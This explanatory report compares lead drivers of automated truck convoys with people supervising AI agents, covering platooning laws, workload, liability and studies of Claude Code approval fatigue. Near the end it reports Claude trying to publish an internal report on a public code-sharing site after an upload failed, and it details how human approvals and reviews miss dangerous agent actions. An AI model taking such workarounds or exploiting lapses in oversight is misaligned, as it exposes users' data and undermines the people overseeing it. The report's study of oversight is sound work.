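The last column also approximates the chance that the driver is still busy with an earlier request when a new one arrives, provided that requests arrive at random, independently and at a steady rate, and the driver handles them one at a time. It overstates this chance for long convoys, because a truck already waiting for help does not normally send another request. If only running trucks can send requests, and job lengths vary randomly around three minutes, the chance is about 27 per cent with four followers and 66 per cent with nine. The average wait is then about one minute with four followers and four minutes with nine,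 both far longer than the ten seconds in the draft standard.

The least realistic assumption is that the trucks need help independently of one another. Trucks 17 metres long with 10-metre gaps pass the same point 1.2 seconds apart at 80 km/h, so all five followers in a six-truck convoy reach the same roadworks within about six seconds of the leader. If one of them can't handle the roadworks, the others may well fail too. The driver might solve the problem for all of them with one decision, such as slowing down or choosing another lane. But if each truck needs separate attention, the driver gets several requests at once, and the average for the journey understates the workload in the busiest minutes.

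A stopped truck also blocks the ones behind it, so a request from the second truck can delay the whole convoy, while a request from the last truck delays only that truck. An operator could reduce these delays by letting followers drive on alone or by having someone in a control room help them. Either change would ease the lead driver's workload but also weaken the case for having a person in front.

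### Interventions in the Beijing tests

Trunk's prospectus contains rare figures on how often people had to step in during long-haul tests in Beijing's automated driving zone up to May 2025. The prospectus does not name the competitors, but the description of "Company I", founded in Inner Mongolia in 2021, matches KargoBot, and that of "Company K", a robotaxi developer founded in 2016 and listed in New York and Hong Kong, matches Pony.ai.

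| Company | Trucks in convoy tests | Convoy distance | Interventions per 10,000 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trunk | 2 | 20,308 km | 1.22 |
| Company I (probably KargoBot) | 6 | 42,789 km | 17.8 |
| Company K (probably Pony.ai) | 2 | 35,886 km | 2.26 |

Pony.ai apparently tested convoys of only two trucks in Beijing, with one follower rather than the four on which it bases its cost projection. KargoBot's distance in these tests was about 0.2 per cent of the 20 million kilometres it claimed by then, so the intervention rate may not represent its work around Ordos.

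A rate of 17.8 per 10,000 kilometres is one intervention every 560 kilometres, or about every seven hours for a truck at 80 km/h. With five followers, the lead driver would face one about every 85 minutes. If each took three minutes, interventions would fill less than 4 per cent of the driver's time, compared with half in the invented example. On these figures, a lead driver would spend far more time waiting for something to go wrong than dealing with it, so staying vigilant would again be a problem.

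The rates have serious limits. They appear to combine convoy driving with tests of single trucks, and Trunk, which published them, has the best score. An attendant in a follower has a full view of the road and can correct a mistake in a second, while a lead driver would have to notice it on a screen. Intervention counts also exclude the cut-ins, lane changes and toll stations that the lead driver handles while the automation is working normally.

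Neither company appears to have published measurements of its lead drivers' workload, attention or fatigue. KargoBot's service has probably produced more hours of this work than all the trials in Europe, Japan and North America combined, and its records could show how often two followers need help at once. There is little public evidence on safety so far. China Daily repeats a claim that KargoBot's convoys are five times safer than manual driving, but gives no crash counts or method of comparison.

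KargoBot is introducing a truck with no cab, which it showed at the Beijing motor show in April 2026. The truck can carry more cargo without a cab, but it has no seat for a safety attendant. If it stops in a traffic lane and can't restart by itself, the lead driver can't climb in and drive it away.

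## Who is legally in charge of the following trucks

Ordinary traffic law assumes that every truck has a driver who decides how closely to follow the vehicle ahead. That assumption doesn't hold in a platoon, so lawmakers have to decide whether the trucks may drive so close together and who must watch the road from the following trucks.

Platooning laws in American states deal mainly with following distance. *Assessing The Impacts and Challenges of Truck Platooning on Highway Infrastructure* (Gaweesh, Eghan and colleagues, 2025) lists 23 states with such laws. Of these, 21 exempt platoons from following-distance rules, but the paper marks only seven as having explicit requirements for drivers.

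### Laws that permit a shorter gap

Alabama normally requires large trucks to stay 300 feet (91 metres) apart outside towns. The purpose of its platoon law, quoted in Simon Law's *Platooning legislation 50 state survey* (2019), is to "exempt the trailing trucks from receiving a citation for following too closely". The *Vehicle Platooning for Safety and Efficiency Act*, a model bill from the American Legislative Exchange Council, a group of conservative state legislators and businesses, similarly provides that following-distance rules "shall not apply to the operator of a non-lead vehicle". This wording implies that each following truck has an operator, and it removes only one of that operator's duties. The operator presumably still has to watch the traffic and drive with care.

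Indiana's exemption is narrower. Under Indiana Code's *Following Other Vehicles; Distance Restrictions* (2023), it applies only "with respect to another motor vehicle in the same vehicle platoon". If a car cuts in between two trucks, the driver of the following truck must again keep a "reasonable and prudent" distance. That driver is responsible for the remaining gap even though the automation chose the original one. Pennsylvania and West Virginia exempt non-lead vehicles without this limit, so their exemptions seem to cover the distance from the car too. However, a lawyer could argue that two trucks with a car between them are no longer a platoon.

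Indiana also gives its permission to the leader. Under Indiana Code's *Leading a vehicle platoon; conditions*, "a person may lead a vehicle platoon" if that person or their organisation has filed a plan and the state has not rejected it. This does not make the leader the driver of the trucks behind.

### A driver in every cab

Minnesota requires every vehicle in a platoon to have a driver in the driver's seat who steers, monitors the system and intervenes when needed, according to the Minnesota Department of Transportation's *Truck Platooning*. If the system malfunctions, each driver takes control of their own truck. When a car cuts in, the automation adjusts the spacing or temporarily pauses platooning.

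Tennessee's 2017 law likewise required a licensed commercial driver to be "present behind the wheel of each commercial motor vehicle". The Tennessee Code adds that the lead vehicle "is not drawing any subsequent vehicle", and Michigan has a similar provision. In both states, a following truck is a separate vehicle with its own driver. Japan instead treated the following trucks as electronically towed and made the lead driver responsible for the whole convoy.

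A driver who must be ready to take over is also working. A trucking industry representative told the North Dakota House Transportation Committee (2019) that both drivers in a two-truck platoon would record their hours as driving because both were still in control. Platooning therefore does not let the second driver rest and then relieve the first at the end of a shift.

Land Line's *Eight states pursue truck platooning rule changes* describes bills introduced in Kentucky, Mississippi and Tennessee in 2023 that would have dropped the requirement for drivers in following trucks. Kentucky's bill passed the legislature but was vetoed, according to Gaweesh and colleagues.

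### Laws that allow an empty following truck

Arkansas's old law left steering, "systems monitoring and intervention" to the human operator of each vehicle. In 2023, the Arkansas General Assembly's *House Bill 1321* rewrote the definition, deleting those words and requiring only "a human operator in the lead vehicle". The bill removed the following driver's duty to monitor the system without giving it to anyone else. That duty might pass to the lead driver, or the automation might be expected to monitor itself.

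The new wording also omits steering. *Ark. Code § 27-51-305* now defines a platooning system as technology that coordinates "acceleration and braking", so the operator of a truck with no one on board would need permission under another law to automate its steering.

Pennsylvania Statutes' *Platooning* limits a platoon to three vehicles and requires a driver in each, except that one non-lead vehicle may use an automated driving system "with or without a driver". The transport department's policy seems stricter, as PennDOT's *Platooning* calls for a trained driver in at least two vehicles, including the leader. Read literally, this policy would save no drivers in a two-truck platoon and one in a three-truck platoon.

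When a truck has no one aboard, responsibility moves from a person to a company. Pennsylvania requires operators of highly automated vehicles to hold a certificate. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2022) reports that the certificate holder is now liable for traffic violations, which removes doubt about whether a safety driver might be liable. The company must also be able to pay at least $1 million per accident, according to the text of the law published by Counsel Stack.

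West Virginia Code's *Platooning* allows every vehicle in a platoon except the lead one to run without a driver. Under the code's *Licensing, titling, and registration*, an automated driving system that is switched on "is considered the driver or operator" for the purposes of traffic law. A truck with no one in it therefore has a legal driver, but software cannot pay a fine or be deterred by one. The vehicle must be insured, so an injured person would still have someone to claim from.

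None of these American laws makes the lead driver the operator of every truck in the platoon. They also differ from Beijing's rules, which let a company remove people from its cabs in stages as it gains experience. An Arkansas operator can start with an empty cab if the state accepts its plan.

### Who can refuse a platoon or break it up

Most of these states ask the operator for a plan covering topics such as routes, equipment and emergencies. In Pennsylvania and West Virginia, the operator may start if the state does not respond within 30 days. In Arkansas, the state has 45 days to respond. Minnesota takes up to 60 days to review a plan, and the operator must wait for approval. The difference matters because reviewing the plan is often the state's only chance to question the gap between trucks or what they will do in an emergency.

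PennDOT can require a platoon already on the road to disengage, and South Dakota's police can suspend one in unsafe conditions. South Dakota's permits are also invalid when visibility falls below half a mile (800 metres) or the road is slippery. Somebody in the platoon has to notice these conditions, and the lead driver is best placed to do so because they have the clearest view.

Few operators have used these laws. PennDOT lists no active platooning applications. Lockridge (2025), in *Truck Platoon in Operation on I-70*, notes that Volvo and Daimler dropped their American platooning projects and that the start-up Peloton closed in 2021. Many of the laws date from when those companies expected to sell platooning systems, and practice has done little to clarify their wording.

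### Canada's trials and ENSEMBLE's two designs

Canada's trial conditions are more explicit. Drivers must stay in their seats, ready to resume manual control, and their training must include simulated faults and cut-ins. If the radio link fails, they must widen the gaps gradually. Gaweesh and colleagues add that the guidelines advise provinces not to extend drivers' permitted hours, even for those who only monitor the system. This advice implies that monitoring is tiring, which is consistent with the Swedish simulator results.

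Ontario's eight-year pilot allows Level 1 and Level 2 platoons of up to three trucks. Drivers need five years' experience and a clean record, and the carrier needs $5 million in liability insurance. The heaviest truck must go first, which should help in an emergency because lighter trucks can often stop in a shorter distance.

Gaweesh and colleagues give Ontario's minimum gap as 20 metres, or 1.7 seconds. These are the same distance only at about 42 km/h. At 90 km/h, a 1.7-second gap is about 42 metres, while a 20-metre gap is 0.8 seconds, which is too short for most drivers to react. A driver could reasonably be held responsible for braking in time at the longer distance but not at the shorter one.

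ENSEMBLE explicitly matched responsibility to what a person can do. It kept each driver responsible for their own truck at gaps of around 1.5 seconds but did not rely on drivers at shorter gaps, and it did not make the lead driver responsible for the operational safety of driverless followers. The American statutes described here, by contrast, mostly let the operator choose the gap. ENSEMBLE's documents are engineering specifications, not laws, and a real platoon would still need national permission, as EDDI's trucks did from Bavaria.

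### Two drivers on Interstate 70

In April 2025, two trucks began carrying freight as a platoon on Interstate 70 between Columbus, Ohio, and Indianapolis. The haulage company EASE Logistics ran them with leader-follower technology that Kratos Defense first developed for the military. The Ohio Department of Transportation's *Ohio and Indiana Deploy Partially Automated Trucks on Interstate 70* explains that the lead driver controls the speed and direction of both trucks. On parts of the route, the second truck steers, accelerates and brakes by itself, but a professional driver sits at its wheel and can switch off the system. EASE required 260 hours of training, five times as much as EDDI's drivers received.

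If a vehicle cuts in, the second truck's cameras and sensors should detect it, and the truck should slow down or stop automatically. The second truck's driver has to judge whether the truck is responding properly. A purple light on the cab shows police that the trucks are electronically linked, which explains why they are driving close together.

The drivers' legal position changes when they cross between Indiana and Ohio. Indiana has a platoon law, but the review by Gaweesh and colleagues does not list Ohio among the states with one. Ohio relies on executive orders, summarised by the US Energy Department's Alternative Fuels Data Center. They require each automated vehicle under test to have a designated operator, who is responsible for its safe operation and for obeying traffic law. The orders define an automated vehicle as one that can perform the whole driving task. It is debatable whether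 a truck that copies a leader meets that definition, but the person at its wheel is the obvious candidate for designated operator.

The second driver's hours also limited the project. *Driving Change*, by Bremer and Failla, explains that the rules on working hours kept the trucks to one round trip of 573 kilometres a day. EASE saved no labour, since it paid two drivers to move two trailers. EASE Logistics' *I-70 Truck Automation Corridor* says the technology can run without a driver, but the company did not test that mode.

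By July 2025, the trucks had covered more than 4,300 kilometres in platooning mode, according to DriveOhio (2025), the state's office for new transport technology. Roeth gives later results for what appears to be the same project. The two trucks drove a combined 39,300 kilometres, platooned 40 per cent of the time and saved 319 gallons (about 1,200 litres) of diesel. Neither account includes how often cars cut in or how often the second driver intervened, and both figures are needed to judge whether that driver's legal duty was realistic.

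Kratos has since promoted a longer journey as "unmanned". In June 2026 one of its platoons left North Carolina for California, a trip of more than 4,000 kilometres, but CDLLife's *Platooning autonomous trucks haul 'critical race equipment' for NASCAR on 2,500-mile trek* notes that a safety operator rode in the following truck. In a state that requires a driver in every cab, it would matter whether that person was licensed and at the wheel, whatever the company called the truck.

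### A late brake and a car in the gap

In a hypothetical case, two such trucks are travelling in Indiana at 90 km/h (25 metres per second) with 29 metres between them. A 5-metre car moves into the middle of the gap, leaving 12 metres in front of it and 12 behind. The traffic ahead stops before the second truck has dropped back. The lead driver has been checking a display, notices late and brakes at 6 metres per second squared.

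The car's driver takes one second to react and then has to brake at 8 metres per second squared to avoid the lead truck. The second truck's automation responds to the car 0.3 seconds later, which is the reaction time EASE claims for the system, but the loaded truck can brake at only 6 metres per second squared. It has 12 metres and needs about 20 to avoid the car, so it hits the car at a relative speed of about 26 km/h.

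The police would probably investigate the second driver first. Indiana's exemption does not cover the distance to the car, and this driver was at the wheel of the truck that hit it. Yet the driver could do nothing useful once the car started to brake, because a person takes longer than 0.3 seconds to react.

The second driver could have prevented the crash only by acting earlier. If the truck had begun to slow gently, at 1 metre per second squared, two seconds before the car braked, it would have stopped about 2 metres short. But that is one second before the lead truck braked, so no brake lights would have prompted the driver. The driver would have had to respond to the car moving in, while the automation was supposed to be doing that.

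The lead driver had a better chance. If the lead truck had started braking one second earlier, it could have stopped in the same place while decelerating at only 4 metres per second squared. The car would then have needed to brake at 4.8, and the second truck could have matched that and stopped with more than 4 metres to spare. The car's occupants could sue the lead driver for negligence, but the lead truck touched nothing, and the car had pulled in close behind it. Since both truck drivers work for EASE, the company would probably pay any damages awarded against either of them. If the trucks belonged to rival companies, each company would have reason to blame the other's driver.

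The software might have prevented the crash without help from either driver. The calculation assumes that the second truck reacts only to the car after the car cuts in. If the truck also responded to the lead truck's radio signal, it would start braking 0.7 seconds before the car does and stop with about 16 metres to spare. The engineers who decide what happens to that signal after a cut-in may have more influence over the outcome than the person at the wheel.

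If the same crash happened in Pennsylvania, with nobody in the second truck and a driver in a third truck behind it, any traffic citation for the second truck would go to the company that holds the certificate, which must also be able to pay damages. The company could not have braked at that moment either, but it chose the software, the gap and the lead driver's training, and could have changed any of them before the trip. Pennsylvania's rule for the empty truck therefore puts responsibility on a party that could have prevented the crash, unlike Indiana's rule, which puts it first on a driver who had little chance to do so.

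Gaweesh and colleagues recommend that drivers bear most of the liability when they control the trucks manually, and say that manufacturers or technology suppliers may bear it when automated systems fail. This crash fits neither case. The second driver was not controlling the truck, and the automation did not fail, since it braked as quickly as its makers promised.

ENSEMBLE's longer gap would not fully protect the second driver either. At 90 km/h, a 1.5-second gap is 37.5 metres, but a car that cuts into the middle of it leaves only about 16 metres, or 0.65 seconds, between itself and the truck behind. Until that truck has dropped back, its driver is responsible for a gap too short for a person to react in.

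## Human-led convoys as a model for supervising AI systems

The second driver on Interstate 70 could be blamed for a crash that no person could have reacted in time to prevent. People who supervise AI agents can be in the same position. An AI agent is a program that carries out a task in many steps, for instance by running commands and changing files. One person can set several agents to work at once, much as a driver can lead a line of automated trucks. Whether convoys are a good model for this kind of supervision depends on what the lead driver contributes.

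Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Rationale Behind Human-Led Autonomous Truck Platooning*, argue that automated trucks still need a human leader. An experienced driver can judge situations that automation rarely meets, such as confusing roadworks or a road hidden by snow. The driver is also a fallback when the automation can't continue. Without one, the truck has to stop beside the highway, where it is a hazard. Lu and colleagues also expect the sight of a professional driver in front to reassure other road users and regulators. They see the arrangement as temporary, because the following trucks could gain experience behind a leader and later drive alone.

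Their paper reports no experiment with drivers. Its main evidence is a review of 53 serious truck crashes in North America between 2021 and 2026. In 31 of them the main cause was something the truck driver did, such as driving while tired, following too closely or going too fast on ice. This is a reason to automate the following trucks, but the lead driver can make the same mistakes. If the leader takes an icy bend too fast, the followers will copy that speed. The review also doesn't compare crashes with distance driven, so it can't show whether human-led convoys would crash less often than other trucks.

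Some trucks already run without a human leader. Lu and colleagues report that the American company Aurora began regular deliveries between Dallas and Houston in 2025 with nobody aboard. Its trucks had covered more than 100,000 miles (160,000 kilometres) before it opened a second route. Another company, Kodiak, uses driverless trucks to carry sand to oil and gas wells. Lu and colleagues expect such services to spread first where the weather and the rules are favourable, so their case for a human leader is strongest on winter roads and in remote areas. The trials in Norway and Alberta tested convoys on roads like these, but every truck had a driver, so the results can't show that one driver in front would be enough.

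### Four jobs in one cab

A lead driver does four jobs that an operator could assign to different people or machines. Each has a counterpart in work with AI agents.

| What the leader supplies | In a convoy | With an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| An example to copy | Followers repeat the leader's path and speed | A person does the first case or agrees a plan |
| Permission | The leader accepts a new follower or starts a lane change | A person approves a command before the agent runs it |
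| Monitoring | The leader checks the trucks behind on a display | A person watches the agent work or reviews its output |
| Rescue | The leader helps a truck that can't continue | A person takes over a task that the agent has failed |

Convoys combine these jobs because the lead driver is the only person present. Software companies can separate them, and have begun to let other AI systems grant some of the permissions and do some of the monitoring.

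### Copying an action without its reason

Following trucks can copy a leader because they reach the same stretch of road moments later, when the leader's choice is usually still right. But they copy the leader's actions regardless of the reason for them, which was the problem the US Army had at junctions. *Distributed Stochastic Model Predictive Control for Human-Leading Heavy-Duty Truck Platoon* (2022) therefore calls for followers that can predict what the leader intends. Li, Yu and Lu (2026), in *Human-Machine Bidirectional Trust-Aware Analysis and Design for Human-Led Truck Platooning*, add that trust has to go both ways, with the driver relying on the followers and the followers interpreting the driver correctly. They offer a conceptual framework and leave experiments to later research.

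An AI agent that learns from a worked example faces the same difficulty. A person might correct the first of 200 customer records by deleting an out-of-date telephone number, then ask the agent to do the rest. The agent might conclude that it should delete every telephone number.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, describe a program that learned to distinguish wolves from huskies using correctly labeled photographs. It seemed to work well, but it relied on snow, which appeared in most of the wolf pictures and not in the husky pictures. It would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf.

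A plan can reduce this risk because it states what the agent is going to do before it starts, so a person can correct a misunderstanding first. People do seem to examine plans. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's agent for writing and running software, reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents for approval, but only 3 per cent of its requests to run a particular command. This suggests that people are more willing to question an agent's general approach than its individual steps, although the rejection rate doesn't show how many of the plans were bad or whether users caught the worst ones.

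Other data also suggest that people do much of their steering at this level. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed 500,000 user interruptions of Claude Code and 500,000 completed stretches of work. The agent's most common reason for stopping by itself was to offer a choice between approaches (35 per cent), and users' most common reason for interrupting it was to supply missing technical information or a correction (32 per cent).

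### When approval becomes a habit

Until August 2026, Claude Code asked for permission by default before running commands or changing files. Users approved 97 per cent of these requests. Most of the commands were probably harmless, and a careful person would have approved them too, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. Testing whether people notice dangerous commands requires deliberately including some among the requests.

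Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid professional testers, who believed they were taking part in a coding study. They knew someone was evaluating them, but not what the test was about. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. An automated check, in which an AI system examines each command, blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

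The testers would have added little to the automated check. They refused only six of the 116 dangerous commands that it missed. A system that ran a command only when both the person and the check approved it would have stopped 89.6 per cent of the dangerous commands, compared with 89.0 per cent for the check alone. The system would have to interrupt the person for every command to gain the extra 0.6 percentage points.

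Refusals also became rarer as sessions went on, from about 17 per cent early on to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. This looks like the vigilance decrement that Mackworth found, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Those who had answered 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

The testers might have taken more care if they had been working on their own projects, with their own files at risk. Anthropic also sells the automated check that did so well. But the refusal rate was only 13.6 per cent, so even if the testers had refused several times as often, they would still have approved many dangerous commands.

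Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses the term "approval fatigue" for when people stop paying close attention to what they approve. According to the company's August figures, 62 per cent of users had at some point switched off permission requests or told the agent not to ask again about a type of command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the requests switched off.

A lead driver gives permission much less often than a user of Claude Code. EDDI's lead drivers had to accept the truck behind only a few times per run, and they didn't have to approve its braking each time. Claude Code's users might have to make dozens or hundreds of permission decisions in a day, nearly all with the same answer.

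In August 2026 Anthropic made the automated check the default for individual subscribers and small teams. The check lets ordinary commands run and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed at something outside the user's own working environment. The company had also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with the automated check. Anthropic had not randomly assigned users to the two settings, so differences in their work may explain some of the gap.

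For high-stakes changes to live systems, Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves. Although people reviewed badly in the experiment, someone who sees two requests a day, both about something important, may read them more carefully than someone who sees 200. The high rejection rate for plans suggests this, although the experiment didn't test it.

### Watching the work and reading the results

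A person who stops approving each step can still watch the agent and interrupt it. Anthropic found that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions of experience let it run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for new users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts work until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

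The company takes this as a sign that experienced users still supervise, but by stepping in when something goes wrong instead of approving each action. That is plausible, and a lead driver supervises a following truck the same way. But experienced users may also set harder tasks, which go wrong more often, or let the agent make mistakes they would once have prevented. The figures include interruptions but not the errors people missed, so they can't show whether the supervision was good.

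Watching also gets harder as turns get longer. Half of Claude Code's turns last less than about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between autumn 2025 and January 2026. Few people will watch a screen for that long. Most are more likely to do something else and read the result afterwards.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) shows what happened to such reading at a software company. In June 2025 its chief technology officer asked engineers to double their output within a year with AI. The measure was the number of pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before accepting. The study followed 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Output per developer doubled by the tenth month.

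| | Before the target | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests (early 2025 = 1) | 1 | 3.1 |
| People reviewing (early 2025 = 1) | 1 | 1.5 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

Multiplying the volume by the shares shows that the number of pull requests with a written human comment rose by about two thirds, only slightly more than the number of reviewers. Each reviewer therefore commented on about as many changes as before. The number of pull requests that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. People were nearly as diligent as before, but they had a fixed amount of attention and the number of pull requests had tripled.

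The median pull request also grew from 35 to 61 lines, so a reviewer would have had about three and a half times as much to read in order to read everything. Reviewers responded by approving more changes without comment. Some of these approvals must have followed a careful reading that found nothing wrong, and others were probably closer to the reflex approvals of Anthropic's testers.

So far, He and colleagues have found no sudden fall in quality. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, and developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the days after one of their AI-written changes. But these measures don't capture security holes, service failures or code that will be hard to maintain, and the study covers a single company that was unusually keen on AI. The target counted only accepted changes, so a manager watching that number would not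 have noticed the loss of human review.

EDDI's lead drivers glanced at the display often, but their monitoring was easier than a code reviewer's because the distance to the truck behind was a single number with a known correct value. A reviewer has to work out what the code should do before judging whether it does it.

### Taking over a task that has gone wrong

An agent that recognises it is having difficulty can ask for help, much as a KargoBot follower can call on the lead driver. Anthropic found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks, it stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it. The company acknowledges that some questions may be unnecessary and that the agent may not stop at the right moments.

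These requests correspond to the announced failures in the simulator experiments, which people handled fairly well. They don't help with silent failures, in which the agent misunderstands the task and confidently carries on. A person then learns of the problem only by checking the work, and the figures from He and colleagues suggest that people check less and less of it.

When Claude Code's automated check has blocked three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent returns to asking the user for approval. This is a takeover in the same sense as on the road, because a user who may have paid no attention for an hour now has to judge an action flagged as suspicious. The arrangement resembles the one Bainbridge described, although the request is at least easy to notice, like the alarm in the American simulator experiments.

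Time matters less than it does on the road, because an agent can usually wait for hours without harm. But the person taking over has to find out what the agent has already done, which could take much longer than looking up at a road. He and colleagues cite earlier research in which AI assistance weakened developers' understanding of their own code. If AI assistance has this effect, the people most likely to take over a failed task may know less and less about it.

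Several requests arriving together are also less of a problem with AI agents than with convoys, because agents can queue without blocking a motorway. But the workload formula for convoys still applies, and a person who spends most of the day helping agents has little time for the other three jobs.

### Meaningful human control

A person can have a hand on the controls and still have no real influence on what happens. Philosophers and lawyers took up this problem in debates about autonomous weapons, where campaigners demanded "meaningful human control" over the use of force. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven tried to define the phrase. They argue that human presence is not enough, for instance if the person is "merely pushing a button in a reflex when a light goes on", a description they take from earlier authors.

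They propose two conditions. The first, tracking, requires the whole system of people and machines to respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the situation, and to the facts that bear on them. If there is a good reason to stop, the system must be able to detect it and stop. The program that looked for snow would fail this condition because it responded to the wrong feature.

Under the second condition, tracing, the outcome must be traceable to at least one person who designed or used the system. That person has to understand what it can do and accept that others may hold them responsible for its effects. The philosophers compare this to drunk driving. A drunk driver may be unable to avoid a crash when it happens, but is responsible for having chosen to drink and drive.

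Santoni de Sio and three other researchers then applied the theory to convoys in a conference paper, *Full platoon control in Truck Platooning* (Calvert, Mecacci and colleagues, 2018). A longer article, *How to ensure control of cooperative vehicle and truck platoons* (Calvert, Mecacci and colleagues, 2021), tests the theory on two invented cases.

In one case, three trucks approach roadworks that close their lane. The lead driver expects the automation to change lanes, begins to doubt that it will, and swerves into the open lane at the last moment. The swerve is too sharp for the following trucks to copy, so their automation hands control to their drivers 1.5 seconds before they reach the roadworks. Neither driver can react in time, and both trucks crash into the roadworks.

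A driver or the automation was in charge of steering at every moment, but Calvert and colleagues conclude that nobody had meaningful control of the following trucks. Their drivers had watched as instructed but had too little time to act. The designers had not built the system for such a swerve. The lead driver got past the roadworks safely but had misunderstood what the automation would do. Meaningful control had also been missing before the crash, since the following drivers would have been just as helpless a kilometre earlier. The case also counts against a simple reading of Lu's argument, because the leader's emergency judgement was right for the first truck but disastrous for the others.

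In the other case, the leader of five trucks takes an earlier exit than planned, hoping to avoid road closures. Some of the following drivers notice in time, take the wheel and stay on the motorway. The others follow the leader into a suburb and miss their delivery slot, and the company blames every driver who arrived late. Calvert and colleagues hold the leader responsible for the detour but think it unfair to hold the following drivers responsible too, because the trucks responded to the leader's plans and gave those behind very little time to object. The same objection applies to laws that leave a following driver responsible for a gap too short to react in.

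*Meaningful human control* (2021) extends the theory to AI systems in general. The theory suggests that a click on "approve" in response to a permission request is weak evidence of control. Anthropic's testers could have refused the dangerous command, so they had control in a narrow sense, but most of them evidently didn't take in what they were approving. A company that knows this and still relies on the click would bear part of the responsibility for the result, just as a drunk driver's responsibility for a crash is traced back to the decision to drink.

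The theory does not require a person in the loop at every moment. An automated check could satisfy the tracking condition better than a tired user if it reliably blocked what people would have good reason to stop, provided that somebody understood its limits and took responsibility for it. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do not specify how reliable such a check must be. One that misses 11 per cent of dangerous commands might be acceptable for files that the user can restore but not for a hospital's records.

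Researchers are still working out how to measure meaningful control. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) describes an experiment that measured both drivers' behaviour and their sense of control over a partly automated car. Both measures are necessary because people can feel in control when they aren't. The Swedish truck drivers may have misjudged their own awareness in the same way.

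### What Article 14 asks of the overseer

The European Union's AI Act makes a similar demand. Article 14 requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them, according to the European Commission's *Article 14*. Under the text reproduced in DATUREX's *Art. 14 AI Act*, this oversight must be effective while the system is in use and should prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights.

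The law firm Mishcon de Reya quotes a requirement that the system enable an overseer to interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar. The overseer should also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine produces.

These requirements cover permission, monitoring and part of rescue, but awareness of automation bias may not achieve much, as the crashes in the Chalmers experiments suggest. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, finds that the Act places the duty mainly on the companies that provide AI systems and doesn't deal adequately with design and context as causes of the bias. A provider can warn about automation bias in the manual, but it can't give overloaded reviewers more time, because the company that uses the system decides how many decisions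 each of them has to check in an hour.

The stop button must bring the system to a halt "in a safe state", which can be difficult. Japan's following trucks, for example, stopped in a traffic lane. An agent that halts halfway through moving a database may leave some records in the old place and some in the new. Designers therefore have to decide in advance where the system can safely stop.

Article 14 covers only systems that the Act classes as high-risk, so it will not affect every agent, and its main effects are still to come. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that an amendment extending the deadlines for high-risk systems came into force on 27 July 2026. According to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a page from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, the rules for the large group of high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III now apply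 from 2 December 2027.

### Where agents differ from following trucks

Trucks in a convoy share one road, so one decision by the lead driver may be enough for all of them. A person supervising five AI agents on five different projects has to make a separate decision for each. The supervisor also has to remember what each agent is trying to do, and learns nothing about one by looking at another.

Mistakes in a convoy are also easy to see. Anyone can tell that a truck is drifting out of its lane, even without knowing where it is going, but software can look tidy, pass its tests and still do the wrong thing. AI systems may also work when nobody is watching. According to Anthropic, Nuro, a company that develops self-driving vehicles, runs research agents overnight and has their finished code ready for review in the morning. The reviewer sees only the finished code and has to reconstruct how the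 agents produced it.

KargoBot's driver handles the most difficult manoeuvres by hand, but people who use AI agents tend to be less involved when the work is harder. Anthropic studied agents that other companies had built on its models and found that people had some involvement in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks and 67 per cent on the most complex. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical when there are many steps, and that complex tasks may come from experienced users, who give agents more freedom.

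Some differences favour the agents. An agent can wait for an answer before it deletes a file, whereas a following truck can't pause to ask whether it should brake. Much of what agents do can also be undone. In a sample of nearly a million actions, only 0.8 per cent appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, though an AI model classified the actions, so the true figure may be different. If agents asked for permission only before these actions, a person would get about eight requests for every thousand actions. But something would have to identify these actions first, and any that it missed would go ahead without a request.

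AI agents can also take steps that nobody demonstrated or requested. Anthropic describes a case among its own staff in which Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. An automated check blocked the attempt. The person had given Claude an ordinary task, and the danger came from the workaround it chose. A truck built only to copy its leader can't improvise a workaround, because it stops when it can't follow.

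Operators can restrict an agent by limiting the files, accounts and websites it can reach. Much like the list of approved junctions for HelmUK's trucks, these limits rule out some of the worst decisions before anyone has to notice them. But they also restrict what the agent can do when the usual way is blocked, and people often use an agent because it can find another way.
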